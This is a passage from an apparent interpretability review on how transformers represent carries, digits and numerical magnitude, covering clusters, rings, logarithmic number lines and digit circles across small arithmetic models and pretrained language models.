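The circles and prisms of the previous section encode digits that appear in the problem or the answer. A network must also compute intermediate quantities, such as whether a column produces a carry. Small models trained on ordinary addition sort these quantities into clusters, and one multiplication model arranges its carries around a ring. In a small subtraction model, the output directions for plus and minus are nearly opposite, although the underlying code is a single scale.

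### Carries and column sums

To add 478 and 256 by hand, we start on the right. The units have a column sum of 8 + 6 = 14, so we write 4 and carry 1. The tens have a column sum of 7 + 5 = 12, which the carry-in raises to 13, so we write 3 and carry 1 again. The hundreds give 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, so the answer is 734. No column can total more than 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so the carry-in is always 0 or 1.

In long multiplication, we add several products of digits in a column, so the carries are larger. The table shows the steps for 47 × 86 = 4042, with columns numbered from the right.

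| Column | Column sum | Carry-in | Total | Digit written | Carry to the next column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 × 6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 × 6 + 7 × 8 = 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 × 8 = 32 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

If S is the column sum and γ the carry-in, the digit is (S + γ) mod 10, and the carry to the next column is (S + γ)/10 rounded down.

### Clusters in addition models

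Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, trained six transformers to add three-digit numbers with sums below 1,000. Each has two layers, two attention heads and 128-dimensional activations. They process the whole problem at once and output all three answer digits together. All six reached perfect accuracy after training on 30% of the 500,500 problems.

Kruthoff ran 20,000 problems through one of these networks and plotted the activations after each block along their first two principal axes. After the first attention block, the first axis separates column sums below 10 from those of 10 or more. The first MLP block tightens these groups, and in the tens and units columns the second axis separates sums of 9 from the rest. In the second layer, the attention block regroups the activations by whether the answer digit needs a carry-in. The last MLP block removes that division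 and leaves one cluster for each answer digit. The other five networks group the activations in the same order, first by column sum and then by carry-in.

The position of the 9 is evidence against a number line for the column sum. The 9 lies off to one side, not between 8 and 10 as it would on a line, so the three groups need two dimensions.

To find out which part of the network adds the carry, Kruthoff removed the last MLP block. On problems where only the hundreds digit needed a carry-in, accuracy for that digit fell to 14%, and the digit was exactly one too low in the other 86% of cases. Similarly, the tens digit was correct in 10% of cases and one too low in 90%. Accuracy on problems without any carry stayed at 90% or more for every digit. The last block therefore needs the information in the second layer's clusters, because it adds 1 in one group and not in the other.

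Kruthoff also compared the final vectors for problems with the same answer digit, using cosines. A 4, for example, can come from a column sum of 4 without a carry-in or from a column sum of 3 with one. In the intact network, these vectors have cosines of roughly 1 with one another. Kruthoff then switched off about 86 of the last block's 128 neurons, chosen because they were more active on problems with carries. The cosine matrix turned into a checkerboard, with problems that needed a carry-in similar to one another and less similar to the rest. The neurons evidently turn the two groups towards a common direction. Kruthoff doesn't give the values in the checkerboard, so the angle between the groups is unknown.

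A related measurement divides the range of the overlaps between these vectors (the largest minus the smallest) after the last MLP block by the range before it. Averaged over the six networks, the ratio was 0.42 for the hundreds, 0.13 for the tens and 0.28 for the units. The units never receive a carry-in, so part of this narrowing must have another cause. The block may also be merging different ways of reaching the same sum, such as 1 + 3 and 2 + 2.

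### Why addition favours categories

Column sums fall into three categories for carrying. A sum of 8 or less never produces a carry, a sum of 10 or more always does, and a sum of 9 does only if it receives one. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) labels these categories 0, 1 and U, for uncertain. The network combines two neighbouring columns by keeping the left one's category unless it is U, in which case it takes the right one's. In 555 + 448, the column sums are 9, 9 and 13, so the categories are U, U and 1, and the carry from the units passes through both of the other columns to give 1003.

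This also explains why Kruthoff's networks separate 9 from the other sums in the tens column. It doesn't explain the same separation in the units column, where there is no carry-in and so 9, like 8, never produces a carry. The separation probably appears there because an MLP block uses the same weights at every position, so a distinction used in one column appears in the others too.

A network could also determine the carry from a graded value, by adding one tenth of the units column's sum to the tens column's sum. The tens column produces a carry whenever the result is at least 10. If the tens sum is 9, a units sum of 9 gives 9.9 and a units sum of 10 gives 10.0, so the smallest gap between no carry and a carry is only 0.1. Each further column makes that gap ten times smaller. If the network uses categories instead, the groups can stay equally far apart however long the numbers are.

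Some networks may nevertheless use a graded code of this kind. Quirke and colleagues trained 46 small transformers on addition, subtraction or both, using 5- to 15-digit numbers. They found that in the models for longer numbers, the activations with and without a carry lie closer together along the carry direction, which they consider consistent with a code that weights each column by its place value.

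They also found the three clusters in every accurate addition model, in plots of individual attention heads' outputs. The clusters' shape varies between heads and models. Their automated search accepted a head as a candidate for this task only if its output showed the expected structure, such as the three clusters. The result therefore shows only that every accurate model contains such heads, and other heads could hold the same information in a different form.

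In five addition models and the models trained on both operations, the output changed in a step when the carry input of the last MLP block was moved gradually from one value to the other. The later computation therefore treats the carry as a category. The step is weak evidence about how earlier layers store the carry, since a network could produce the same step by applying a threshold to a number line.

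Single-layer networks without a full set of categories make errors in addition. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, studied one that can add 45 and 55 but often fails on 445 + 555, where the carry has to cross several columns. They propose that its MLP block looks up each answer digit from three inputs. The digit's own column has ten possible values, the next column to the right has three, and the column after that has two. The block could memorise the resulting 60 combinations, but they did not verify the lookup experimentally. Kruthoff's one-layer networks also made errors, and their activations follow the order of the digits from 0 to 9 but never separate by whether a carry-in is needed.

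### A pentagon of digit pairs

In one two-layer network, Kruthoff found that after the second attention block, the activations at the position of the tens digit form a pentagon. Its corners hold the pairs {0,5}, {1,6}, {2,7}, {3,8} and {4,9}, in that order, so the digits lie on a circle with period 5. The next principal axis separates the two digits in each pair, with 0 to 4 on one side and 5 to 9 on the other.

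The result is shaped like the prism in Bai and colleagues' multiplication model, but its two faces hold 0 to 4 and 5 to 9 instead of the even and odd digits. If the pentagon and the third axis contributed equally, 0 and 4 would have a cosine of 0.65, as in that prism, but 4 and 8 would have a cosine of −0.35 because they are on different faces. The cosine matrix would therefore not be circulant.

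Problems with and without a carry-in form separate pentagons, one rotated by one corner relative to the other. We would expect this if the network has not yet added the carry. An answer digit of 4 that includes a carry comes from a column sum ending in 3, so its activation lies at the corner for 3.

The rotation affects any cosine matrix that groups these activations by answer digit. Suppose half of the problems with the answer digit 4 include a carry-in. In the plane of the pentagon, the group then consists of two bundles of vectors 72 degrees apart, and the average cosine between its vectors is (1 + cos 72°)/2 = 0.65. If we grouped the same activations by the last digit of the column sum, the average would be 1. A low cosine within a group can therefore mean that the researcher has sorted the activations by a quantity the network has not calculated yet.

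### A ring of carries in multiplication

Carries in multiplication take many values, and the exact value matters, so three categories are not enough. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) studied how a small transformer represents these carries. Their network has six layers, four attention heads, 256-dimensional activations and 4.8 million parameters outside the embeddings. It multiplies two four-digit numbers and writes the eight digits of the answer directly, starting with the most significant. They trained it on one million problems, chosen so that cases with many non-zero carries were common.

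When spaces separated the digits, the network got 89%, 80% and 78% of the held-out products exactly right in three training runs. In the only run without spaces, it got 1%, about the same as the ordinarily trained network of Bai and colleagues. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that spaces help because a transformer predicts each token from the position before it. Without spaces, that position also has to represent the previous digit, while the position of a space only has to predict the next one. The researchers did not test whether the benefit comes instead from the extra positions available for computation.

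They call the space before a digit its prediction slot. When they plotted the activations at these slots along the leading principal axes, each column formed a ring-shaped cloud. Problems in which every carry-in is zero filled only a short arc, and problems with seven non-zero carries filled almost the whole ring. The encoding could be the same in both sets, since a set with more distinct carries covers more of the same shape.

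To find out what position on the ring encodes, they used a diffusion map. This method links each activation to its near neighbours, then assigns coordinates so that points are close together if a random walk along the links passes easily between them. In column 3 (the thousands digit), the points after layer 3 are ordered around the ring by their carry-in. After layer 5, the last layer (numbering starts at 0), that order is gone and the points are grouped by the digit the network is about to write.

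A curve in a diffusion map on its own is weak evidence against a number line, because a straight line also appears curved there. For points spread evenly along a line from x = 0 to x = 1, the first two coordinates are proportional to cos(πx) and cos(2πx). Since cos(2πx) = 2cos²(πx) − 1, the plot is a parabola. The principal component plots are more informative because a projection onto fixed axes can't bend a straight line. A thermometer code, in which every step goes in a new direction, would produce an arc in a principal component plot, but its ends would stay far apart. The nearly closed rings therefore make both a number line and a thermometer code unlikely.

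Satariyan and colleagues don't report cosines, but we can calculate the angles for an ideal ring. The largest possible carry into column 3 is 26. If the carries 0 to 26 were spaced evenly around a full circle, neighbours would be about 13 degrees apart, carries that differ by 13 would be almost opposite, and 0 would be next to 26. Nothing in the arithmetic requires 0 and 26 to be similar. Carries of 3 and 13 produce the same digit for any given column sum, so it would be more natural to place them together, but on this ring they would be 133 degrees apart. The network would still have to convert the carry into its effect on the digit, which fits the change of order by layer 5. The ring may close simply because the network bends a long sequence of values into a few dimensions, as in the character-counting model of Gurnee and colleagues.

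### Patching the carry

To test whether the network uses these activations, Satariyan and colleagues copied them between problems with different carries. Suppose two problems both have a column sum of 80. The first has a carry-in of 10, so its digit is 0, and the second has a carry-in of 5, so its digit is 5. If copying an activation from the second problem into the first makes the network write 5 there, the activation has transferred the effect of the smaller carry.

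The column sums have to match because they also determine the digit. For each problem, the experiment used the donor with the closest column sum, which was an exact match in 90 to 96% of cases. In a comparison on column 4 with all layers patched, matched donors produced the expected digit in 85 to 95% of cases. Replacing the activation with the average over all donors produced it in about 10%, the rate expected from guessing.

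For column 3, Satariyan and colleagues replaced carries of 10 with carries of 5, one layer and one position at a time. After layers 0 and 1, patching any single position changed at most 11% of the digits to the expected value. From layer 2 onwards, patching worked mainly at the column's own prediction slot, with success rates of 46%, 67% and 84% after layers 2, 3 and 4. Patching after layer 5 always transfers the donor's answer because no later layer can change it, so they treat it only as a check.

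They also varied the difference between the two carries and checked whether the digit shifted by the same amount. For column 3, it did in 95 to 100% of cases. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 0.84, because this test measured the shift from the network's own earlier digit and averaged over two networks.

The carry into column 4 first appears at a different column's slot. Patching column 4's own slot had no effect up to layer 3. The carry was instead at the slot for column 5, which comes just before column 4 in the written answer and also depends on that carry. Patching the column 5 slot after layers 2 and 3 changed 36 to 39% of the column 4 digits, and patching column 4's own slot after layer 4 changed 15%. Anyone measuring cosines for this carry would therefore have to choose the position carefully, because the network does not first assemble it at column 4's own slot.

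These experiments can't show whether the slot holds the carry alone or the total of the column sum and the carry, as Satariyan and colleagues acknowledge. Both problems in a pair have the same column sum, so copying either quantity produces the same digit. The researchers suggest using pairs whose column sums end in different digits. For example, the donor could have a column sum of 83 and a carry-in of 5, for a total of 88. Patching its slot into the first problem, whose column sum is 80, would produce the digit 5 if the slot held only the carry (80 + 5 = 85) and 8 if it held the total.

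The experiments also don't test the ring itself, because replacing all 256 entries of an activation transfers whatever the slot contains, however it is arranged. A direct test would rotate the activation around the ring by the angle of a few carries and leave the rest of it unchanged. The geometric evidence comes from only one trained network per figure.

Most of the network's remaining errors are in columns 3 and 4, and almost all are off by one. Satariyan and colleagues attribute them to a small error in the carry or in the angle of the digit code. But a small error on a number line would also turn a 7 into a 6 or an 8, so these mistakes aren't evidence that the network encodes digits on a ring rather than a line.

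### Plus and minus as opposite directions

One of the few direct measurements of the angle between two output directions comes from a one-layer transformer trained to subtract numbers from 0 to 99. The model has to write a plus or minus sign before the size of the answer. Each token has a vector whose 512 entries show how much each MLP neuron raises or lowers that token's score. The vectors for plus and minus are about 0.83π radians (149 degrees) apart, which gives a cosine of −0.86. Most of the vectors for numbers are less than 90 degrees from one another.

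Nobody centred these vectors, so the opposition is not the automatic result of subtracting the mean of two groups. A binary choice doesn't force it either. The ratio of the two probabilities is

p(+)/p(−) = exp(s₊ − s₋),

where s₊ and s₋ are the two scores. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same vector to both output vectors would not affect the choice between the signs, even if that vector were large enough to make the two nearly parallel.

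Ordinary training encourages opposite directions, though. If plus is correct and the network gives it a probability of 0.7 and minus 0.3, training raises the score for plus in proportion to its shortfall from 1, which is 0.3, and lowers the score for minus in proportion to its probability, also 0.3. As long as other tokens have almost no probability, the two output vectors receive equal and opposite updates. They would end up exactly opposite if they started from zero and received no other updates.

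The model's two sign vectors are not exactly opposite, which implies that they share a component. If they are equally long, that component makes up about 7% of each vector's squared length. It plausibly arises because both signs have to outscore the numbers at the sign position. The number vectors may be partly aligned for a similar reason, since every number has to outscore the signs at the next position.

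Although the directions for plus and minus are opposite, the network computes the sign from a scalar code with a threshold where a and b are equal, rather than storing it as two separate categories. Before the ReLU, the input to many neurons is close to a linear function of a − b. Replacing the inputs of all 512 neurons with their best linear fits reduced accuracy on the sign only from 98.5% to 97.9%. When a is at least as large as b, the score for plus stays at a high default. As b grows beyond a, that score falls steadily and the score for minus rises.

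The same network writes the size of the answer by combining the linear term with waves of three main frequencies. A single MLP block can therefore hold both linear and periodic codes, and an angle between two output tokens describes only a small part of it.

### Cosines between carries, counts and other states

Few studies of small models report average cosines between groups defined by a carry, a count or an intermediate result. The closest numerical result is from Quirke and colleagues, who measured cosines between directions for carrying and borrowing in a model trained on both addition and subtraction.

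Each direction runs from the activations without a carry or borrow to those with one. The direction for borrowing in subtractions with a positive answer had a cosine of about 0.9 in absolute value (roughly 26 degrees) with the one for negative answers. The direction for carrying in addition had a cosine of only about 0.21 (roughly 78 degrees) with the borrowing direction, so addition seems to use a largely separate axis. Two centred groups always lie in opposite directions, but that doesn't affect this comparison, because the axes come from different kinds of problem. The absolute value hides the sign, so the two borrowing directions could be nearly the same or nearly opposite. The figures also come from only one trained model.

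*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) compares a pretrained language model's activations on prompts that require the same addition in one column, using the MLP neurons associated with that column. For example, 154 + 635 and 137 + 611 both have 1 + 6 in the hundreds. In layer 15, the average cosine was 0.84 for prompts with the same addition in the units and 0.72 for random pairs. For the hundreds in layer 17, it was 0.76 against 0.51. The high similarity between random pairs suggests that the activations share a large component. Prompts with the same addition also contain the same two digits, so their extra similarity could come from the inputs instead of the sum. Comparing 1 + 6 with 2 + 5 would help to separate the two.

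*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) averages centred cosines by count, again in a pretrained model. It compares the vectors that attention heads produce for strings of 5 to 49 characters with those for each position in a string. The cosine is highest where the position matches the length, falls as they move apart, then rises slightly again. Centring alone would give an average cosine of only about −0.02 with 45 lengths, so it can't explain this pattern. The rise at large distances is the ringing expected when many counts share a few dimensions.

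Small counting networks can also use a plain scalar code. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) describes a network with 45-dimensional activations and only two MLP neurons that counts how often a token occurs in a sequence of ten, with 99.9% accuracy. The network uses a special token at the start of the sequence as a reference. Attention weights sum to 1, so the reference gets less weight when there are more copies of the counted token. In an idealised version where each copy and the reference get equal weight, the reference's weight is 1/2 for one copy, 1/3 for two and 1/4 for three. The MLP block responds only to this weight, so one direction encodes the whole count, in uneven steps.

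Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, also trained small transformers to count, but they describe the geometry with principal components and nearest-centroid accuracy, the share of activations that lie closest to the mean for their own count. In their results for the pretrained model Qwen3-8B answering without written reasoning, three principal components explain 98.1% of the variation among the mean vectors for different counts, but only 46% of individual activations lie closest to the correct mean. A cosine matrix of the means could therefore look orderly even though activations for different counts overlap heavily.

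Opposite directions can also arise among many values at once. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* examines a small recurrent network, which reads its input step by step, as it tracks repeated shuffles of five objects. There are 60 possible states, and at one stage the network groups them into 20 classes of three. The mean vectors of these classes lie roughly at the corners of a dodecahedron in three dimensions, and these corners form opposite pairs. This shape suits the task because a dodecahedron has 60 rotations that combine in the same way as the 60 shuffles, and three of them leave any given corner in place.

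In a perfect dodecahedron, every corner has one exact opposite, with a cosine of −1. Its cosines with the other 18 corners are 0.75 for three, 0.33 for six, −0.33 for six and −0.75 for three. Centring 20 groups requires only that the cosines average about −0.05, so the ten opposite pairs come from the structure the network learned.

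## Compressed and curved number lines in pretrained language models

The clearest ordered codes for numbers come from language models trained on ordinary text, where numbers are prices, dates and populations, and their rough size often matters more than their last digit. Approximate size is of little help to a small network trained on arithmetic, which has to get every digit right. In the language models, the activations for two numbers usually become less alike as the difference between the numbers grows, although the same models also have periodic codes for digits. Researchers disagree about how the numbers are spaced and whether they lie along a single axis.

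### Even steps or logarithmic steps

The probes in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* estimated the base-2 logarithm of each number rather than the number itself. "Linearly" in the title therefore means that a weighted sum of the activation's entries recovers the logarithm, which is compatible with a compressed scale. Later papers nonetheless cite the result as evidence that models space numbers evenly.

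The probes fitted numbers of 2 to 10 digits very closely at every layer of LLaMA-2 and Mistral-7B. But because the numbers span such a wide range and the dataset contains equally many of each length, a probe that detected only the number of digits would reach an R² of about 0.99. In the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the probe's estimates depended mainly on the number of digits. By layer 10 they followed the true values closely, but in every layer of every model, fewer than half of the estimates were within 1% of the true value.

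In the same study, pushing Mistral-7B's activations along the probe's direction in layers 14 to 19 led the model to give a larger answer in 73% of addition problems. In one example, its answer to 2936 + 3519 changed from 6455 to 12515. Any larger answer counted as a success, so the experiment shows that the direction affects the size of the answer, but it doesn't show how values are spaced along that direction.

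*Number Representations in LLMs* measured the spacing between numbers in the models' activations. The models had to repeat numbers from 1 to 20 and from bands of 40 numbers around 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten. The study projected the activations just before each answer onto their first principal axis, then fitted a scaling index β, the factor by which the step from one band to the next grows. β is 10 on an evenly spaced number line, where the step from 1,000 to 10,000 is ten times as long as the step from 100 to 1,000, and 1 on a logarithmic line, where the steps are equal.

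| Model | β on the first principal axis | β on an axis fitted to the values |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.33 | 1.93 |

In all six models, the spacing of numbers along the first principal axis is far closer to logarithmic than to even. The numbers are also in nearly the right order in five of the models, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.97, but the correlation for LLaMA-3.1-8B is 0.41.

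Larger numbers are also longer strings, so the study repeated the experiment with random letter strings of matching lengths. In LLaMA-2-7B, the letter strings were much less well ordered than the numbers, with a rank correlation of 0.45 compared with 0.97. In Pythia-2.8B, the results were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.89 for letter strings and 0.94 for numbers, and a β of 0.53 and 0.54. The compression in Pythia may therefore reflect string length more than numerical value.

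The last column of the table comes from partial least squares, a method that chooses the axis using the numbers' known values. According to the study, supervised methods like this can hide the compression. The difference between the columns is also evidence against a scalar code. If all the variation lay along one direction, projecting it onto another axis would only shift and rescale the values, and β would stay the same. The two columns come from different layers, which could explain part of the gap, but in GPT-2 Large the layers are adjacent and β still doubles. The first principal axis held only 31 to 60% of the variation, so the numbers could be spaced differently along other directions.

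### A test based on Weber's law

Weber's law states that the smallest difference people can notice is a fixed proportion of the quantity. Someone who can only just tell 10 from 12 will also only just tell 100 from about 120. A mind with a logarithmic number line would behave this way, because equal ratios are equal distances on such a line.

In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether language models have the same geometry. Cacioli put each of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five sentences, such as "The number 50 is a quantity", and averaged the five activations for each number. Cacioli then measured the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) and the ordinary distance between all 325 pairs of averages. The main models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct added later.

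At the layers with the clearest pattern in Llama, the difference between two numbers' logarithms explained 83 to 88% of the variation in cosine distance, while the plain difference explained 14 to 32%. The logarithmic difference also fit better at all 16 later layers of both main models, with either measure of distance. Qwen showed the same pattern, but the fit was weaker, with an R² of at most 0.54 before the final layer.

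Cacioli argues that this reconciles the earlier findings, because a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short range, so a linear probe can recover values even if the whole scale is compressed. The curve is nearly straight between 900 and 1,000, but over all the numbers up to 1,000, a straight line explains only about 75% of the variation in log n. There was also less to reconcile than Cacioli assumes, because the earlier probes had already estimated logarithms.

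To separate the effect of a number's size from that of its length, the study compared log-magnitude and digit count as explanations of the distances. Log-magnitude accounted for 55 to 63% of the variation and digit count for 8 to 15%, each after controlling for the other, so length contributes to the pattern but is not its main cause. The test provides little evidence about individual digits. Every number above 15 in the set ends in 0, so periodic codes for the last digit could hardly show up.

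The study also fitted distances based on nᵏ, where k = 1 gives even spacing and values near 0 give nearly logarithmic spacing. The best k was about 0.01 in every model. At that value the spacing is practically logarithmic, since the step from 1 to 10 (0.0233) is almost as large as the step from 100 to 1,000 (0.0244). Such a uniform result could mean that the fit stopped at its lower limit for k, in which case the compression might be stronger still.

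These results don't establish that the numbers lie along a single axis. The study's main comparison uses rank correlations, which depend only on how pairs of numbers rank by distance. A thermometer code with thresholds at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would rank the pairs almost the same way as a logarithmic line, even though each of its steps goes in a new direction. Cacioli accepts this limit and claims only that the distances are compressed.

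The frequency of numbers in text may explain the compression. Cacioli found that in 500,000 web documents, the frequency of a number n was roughly proportional to n to the power −0.77, so 10 was about six times as common as 100. Theories of efficient coding predict that a system with limited capacity will give more room to common values, which here are small numbers. Testing this explanation would require training models on text with a different distribution of numbers, which the study did not do.

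The study also found only weak evidence that models use this geometry. Moving activations along the magnitude direction in an early layer of Llama changed its comparisons of quantities about four times as much as moving them in random directions. In the later layer with the clearest geometry, the ratio was only 1.2. A probe with 4,096 weights can fit 26 numbers perfectly along many directions, so the later layer may use a direction that the experiment missed.

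### How the spread changes with size

*Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (Cacioli, 2026) reused the activations from Llama and Mistral to measure how much each number's activation varies between the five sentences. In people and animals, the variability of estimates grows in proportion to the quantity, an exponent of +1. In the models, the exponent for the full activations was between −0.03 and −0.05. Along the magnitude axis it was −0.19 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the spread at 1,000 was about a quarter of the spread at 1.

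Cacioli concludes that the models have the geometry of biological number systems but the opposite pattern of noise. This conclusion depends on comparing two different scales. On a logarithmic axis, a constant spread produces errors proportional to the number. For example, an error of 0.1 in the natural logarithm is an error of about 1 at 10 and about 100 at 1,000. If the spread along the axis falls as n to the power −0.19, the error in the number itself grows as n to the power 0.81, which is slightly less than proportional but far from the opposite of the biological pattern.

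The smaller spread also does not make large neighbours easy to tell apart. On a logarithmic axis, 1,000 and 1,001 are about 700 times closer together than 1 and 2. Even with a quarter of the spread, their gap relative to the spread is almost 200 times smaller.

A number's spread had a correlation of about 0.84 with how often the number appears in text. Cacioli suggests that common numbers occur in more varied contexts and so have more variable activations. But small numbers are also more common, so the correlation can't separate the effect of frequency from that of size. Five sentences also give only a rough estimate of spread.

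The smaller spread could also distort the mean pairwise cosine between single activations, making large numbers look more alike than small ones. The Weber's-law study largely avoided this problem by comparing averages.

### The same digits in different tasks

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, compared the vectors for 1 to 9 in sentences about quantities, comparisons, sums, products, order, parity and prime numbers. They used BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Qwen2.5 trained further on mathematics. Leaving aside the parity and prime sentences, the cosine between the vectors for two digits fell as their difference grew and as their ratio grew. On a logarithmic line, 8 and 9 should also be more similar than 1 and 2. BERT had this pattern in every task, but the version of Qwen2.5 trained on mathematics had it only in some.

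In the parity sentences, the mathematical model's axis from even to odd digits was at 88.8 degrees to its magnitude axis. Hu and colleagues interpret this as independent coding of parity and magnitude, but their choice of digits makes a right angle likely. The odd digits from 1 to 9 average 5, and so do the even ones, so if the digits are evenly spaced along a line, the difference between the two groups' means has no component along it.

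The same reasoning helps explain why the axis between prime and composite numbers was tilted, at 68.8 degrees to the magnitude axis. The primes 2, 3, 5 and 7 average 4.25, while the composites 4, 6, 8 and 9 average 6.75. Another problem is that one of the sentences begins "The set of odd numbers includes", so the activation at the digit can contain information from the word "odd" as well as the digit's parity.

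Different tasks used largely different directions. The main axes of one task usually explained less than 20% of the variation in another. After the best linear mapping, the correlations between tasks rose to 0.80–0.90 for most pairs. A flexible linear map can match a few dozen activations partly by chance, so Hu and colleagues also ran a stricter test that allowed only a shift, a rotation and one change of scale. The remaining mismatch averaged 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled the digits. This supports the view that the tasks share an arrangement of digits but place it differently in activation space, as Juan and colleagues found for sums and differences in text and images.

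The shuffled results may also be evidence against a plain number line. If the mismatch is on the usual scale, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no match, shuffling nine evenly spaced points on a line would give a mismatch of about 0.88 on average, because no rotation can restore their order. Much lower values would mean the digits spread out in many directions, so a rotation can match almost any relabelling.

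### Counting characters on a curve

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, provides the most detailed example of an ordered quantity on a curve. When text has a fixed line width, the model has to predict a line break if the next word won't fit. Gurnee and colleagues studied how it tracks the number of characters since the last break, which isn't written in the text.

A linear probe recovered this count early in the network with an R² of 0.985, as it would from a number line. But when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variation took six principal axes. The curve still represents a single quantity, because changing the count only shifts the average forwards or backwards along it.

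The curve makes neighbouring counts easier to tell apart. After normalisation, the points on a straight line cover at most 180 degrees, so 150 counts would be about 1.2 degrees apart on average. The model could space them further apart before normalisation only by making some vectors very long. A full circle would double the angle to 2.4 degrees. If we add a second circle of equal radius in a perpendicular plane, and the counts go around it five times as fast, neighbouring counts are 8.6 degrees apart and all the vectors still have the same length.

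A drawback of curving the number line is ringing, which gives some distant counts similar representations. The ringing in Haiku becomes stronger in later layers, where the model distinguishes neighbouring counts more sharply.

In the first layer, each of several attention heads produces an output that lies almost along a single direction. These outputs add up to a curve because the heads respond to different ranges of the count. The outputs of five such heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and those of eleven heads across two layers reach 0.97.

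To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the curve's main dimensions from the activations. This harmed predictions substantially only where the next token was a line break. They also replaced the six-dimensional position for one count with the average position for another, which changed whether the model broke the line.

### Comparing two curves by rotation

The model must also compare the current count with the line width, which it stores on a second curve at earlier line breaks. An attention head does this by transforming the current token's vector with one matrix and the vectors at earlier tokens with another, then attending most where the dot product of the results is largest.

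Before these matrices act, the directions for the count and the line width are loosely related, with a maximum cosine of about 0.25. In one of the heads that detect the end of a line, the matrices rotate the curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, and the maximum cosine rises to almost 1. The head therefore attends to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width. In another head from the same layer, chosen at random, the two curves are almost unrelated.

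A simple circle shows why this works. Suppose both quantities turn by 2 degrees per character and the head rotates the count forward by 10 degrees. For a count i and a line width k, the dot product is then proportional to

cos(2(k − i − 5)°),

which is largest when exactly five characters remain. With one coordinate for each quantity, the dot product would be proportional to i × k. That product grows with both numbers, so it is larger for a half-full line of 100 characters than for a full line of 40.

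A single head of this kind can't identify every distance. For example, the first head that Gurnee and colleagues examine gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Other heads in the same layer use different offsets, and the sum of the heads' outputs separates all the distances.

Late in the network, the model combines the remaining space with the length of the next word. At that stage both quantities lie on only moderately curved lines in perpendicular subspaces, and a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that less curvature is enough because these counts cover a smaller range.

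### Whether size has a single axis

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar curves in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. For the depth of nested brackets, one principal axis held more than 90% of the variation between the average activations. Either a number line or a single outlier could produce this result. In Gemma-2-2B, the vectors for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical and depth 0 points in a different direction, so this code may do little more than distinguish depth 0 from the rest.

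The results for numbers in web text were less orderly. Bassi and Tomar grouped these numbers by order of magnitude, from single digits to hundreds of millions. The group averages needed four or five axes and were in no clear order, and linear probes reached a test R² of only 0.54 to 0.69. Very large numbers are rare in web text, so noisy averages could explain some of the disorder. But the contrast with the Weber's-law study suggests that fixed sentences make the encoding look more orderly than it is in ordinary text.

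In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) found the same contrast using a single method. They trained linear probes to read log-magnitude from Mistral-7B. The R² was above 0.998 on artificial questions that mixed ordinary and scientific notation, such as 580 and 5.7 × 10², but 0.51 on numbers in scientific papers. R² also depends on how widely the numbers vary, but the median error rose too, from 2.3% to 19.06% of the number.

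Even the near-perfect result does not imply a shared axis. Suppose a model stores a size s as (s, 0) in ordinary notation and as (0, s) in scientific notation. A probe with weights (1, 1) reads both perfectly, although the two axes are perpendicular. A probe trained only on ordinary notation would learn the weights (1, 0) and give the same output for all numbers in scientific notation, regardless of their size.

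Mistral-7B's number encoding is somewhere between this example and a single axis. When Yuchi and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary notation and tested it on scientific notation, the R² fell to 0.56. When they trained on scientific notation and tested on ordinary notation, it fell to 0.34. The two notations probably share part of their encoding, although a common axis with a different zero point for each notation would also lower these scores.

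Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers with different roles in the scientific papers may occupy different subspaces. A year, a sample size and a temperature could then each have an ordered code without sharing an axis. The differences between tasks in Hu and colleagues' study make this plausible, but nobody has yet sorted the numbers in the papers by role and fitted a probe to each group.

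## Digit circles and helices in pretrained language models

On a compressed number line, 847 and 848 are almost at the same point, yet language models can often add such numbers exactly. Since 2024, researchers have found that these models also place numbers on several circles, where positions repeat every 2, 5, 10 or more steps. On the circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, 40 shares a point with 50 but not with 41, even though 41 is closer to it on a number line.

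### Errors in single digits

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) started from the mistakes models make in addition. The sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and a model that gets it wrong is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. They gave Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, 5,000 sums of seven numbers, and most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the model represented numbers as positions on a line, noise would mostly produce small errors. The model writes any number up to 999 as one token, so the errors did not come from writing the digits one by one.

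They also asked the model which of two numbers is larger, using pairs that differ in one digit. It was right in 94% of cases when the units differed, 97% when the tens differed and 92% when the hundreds differed. If the model used a number line, it should find 121 and 721 far easier to tell apart than 121 and 122. The comparisons are cleaner evidence than the sums because they involve no carries, and a missed carry could also shift a sum by exactly 10 or 100.

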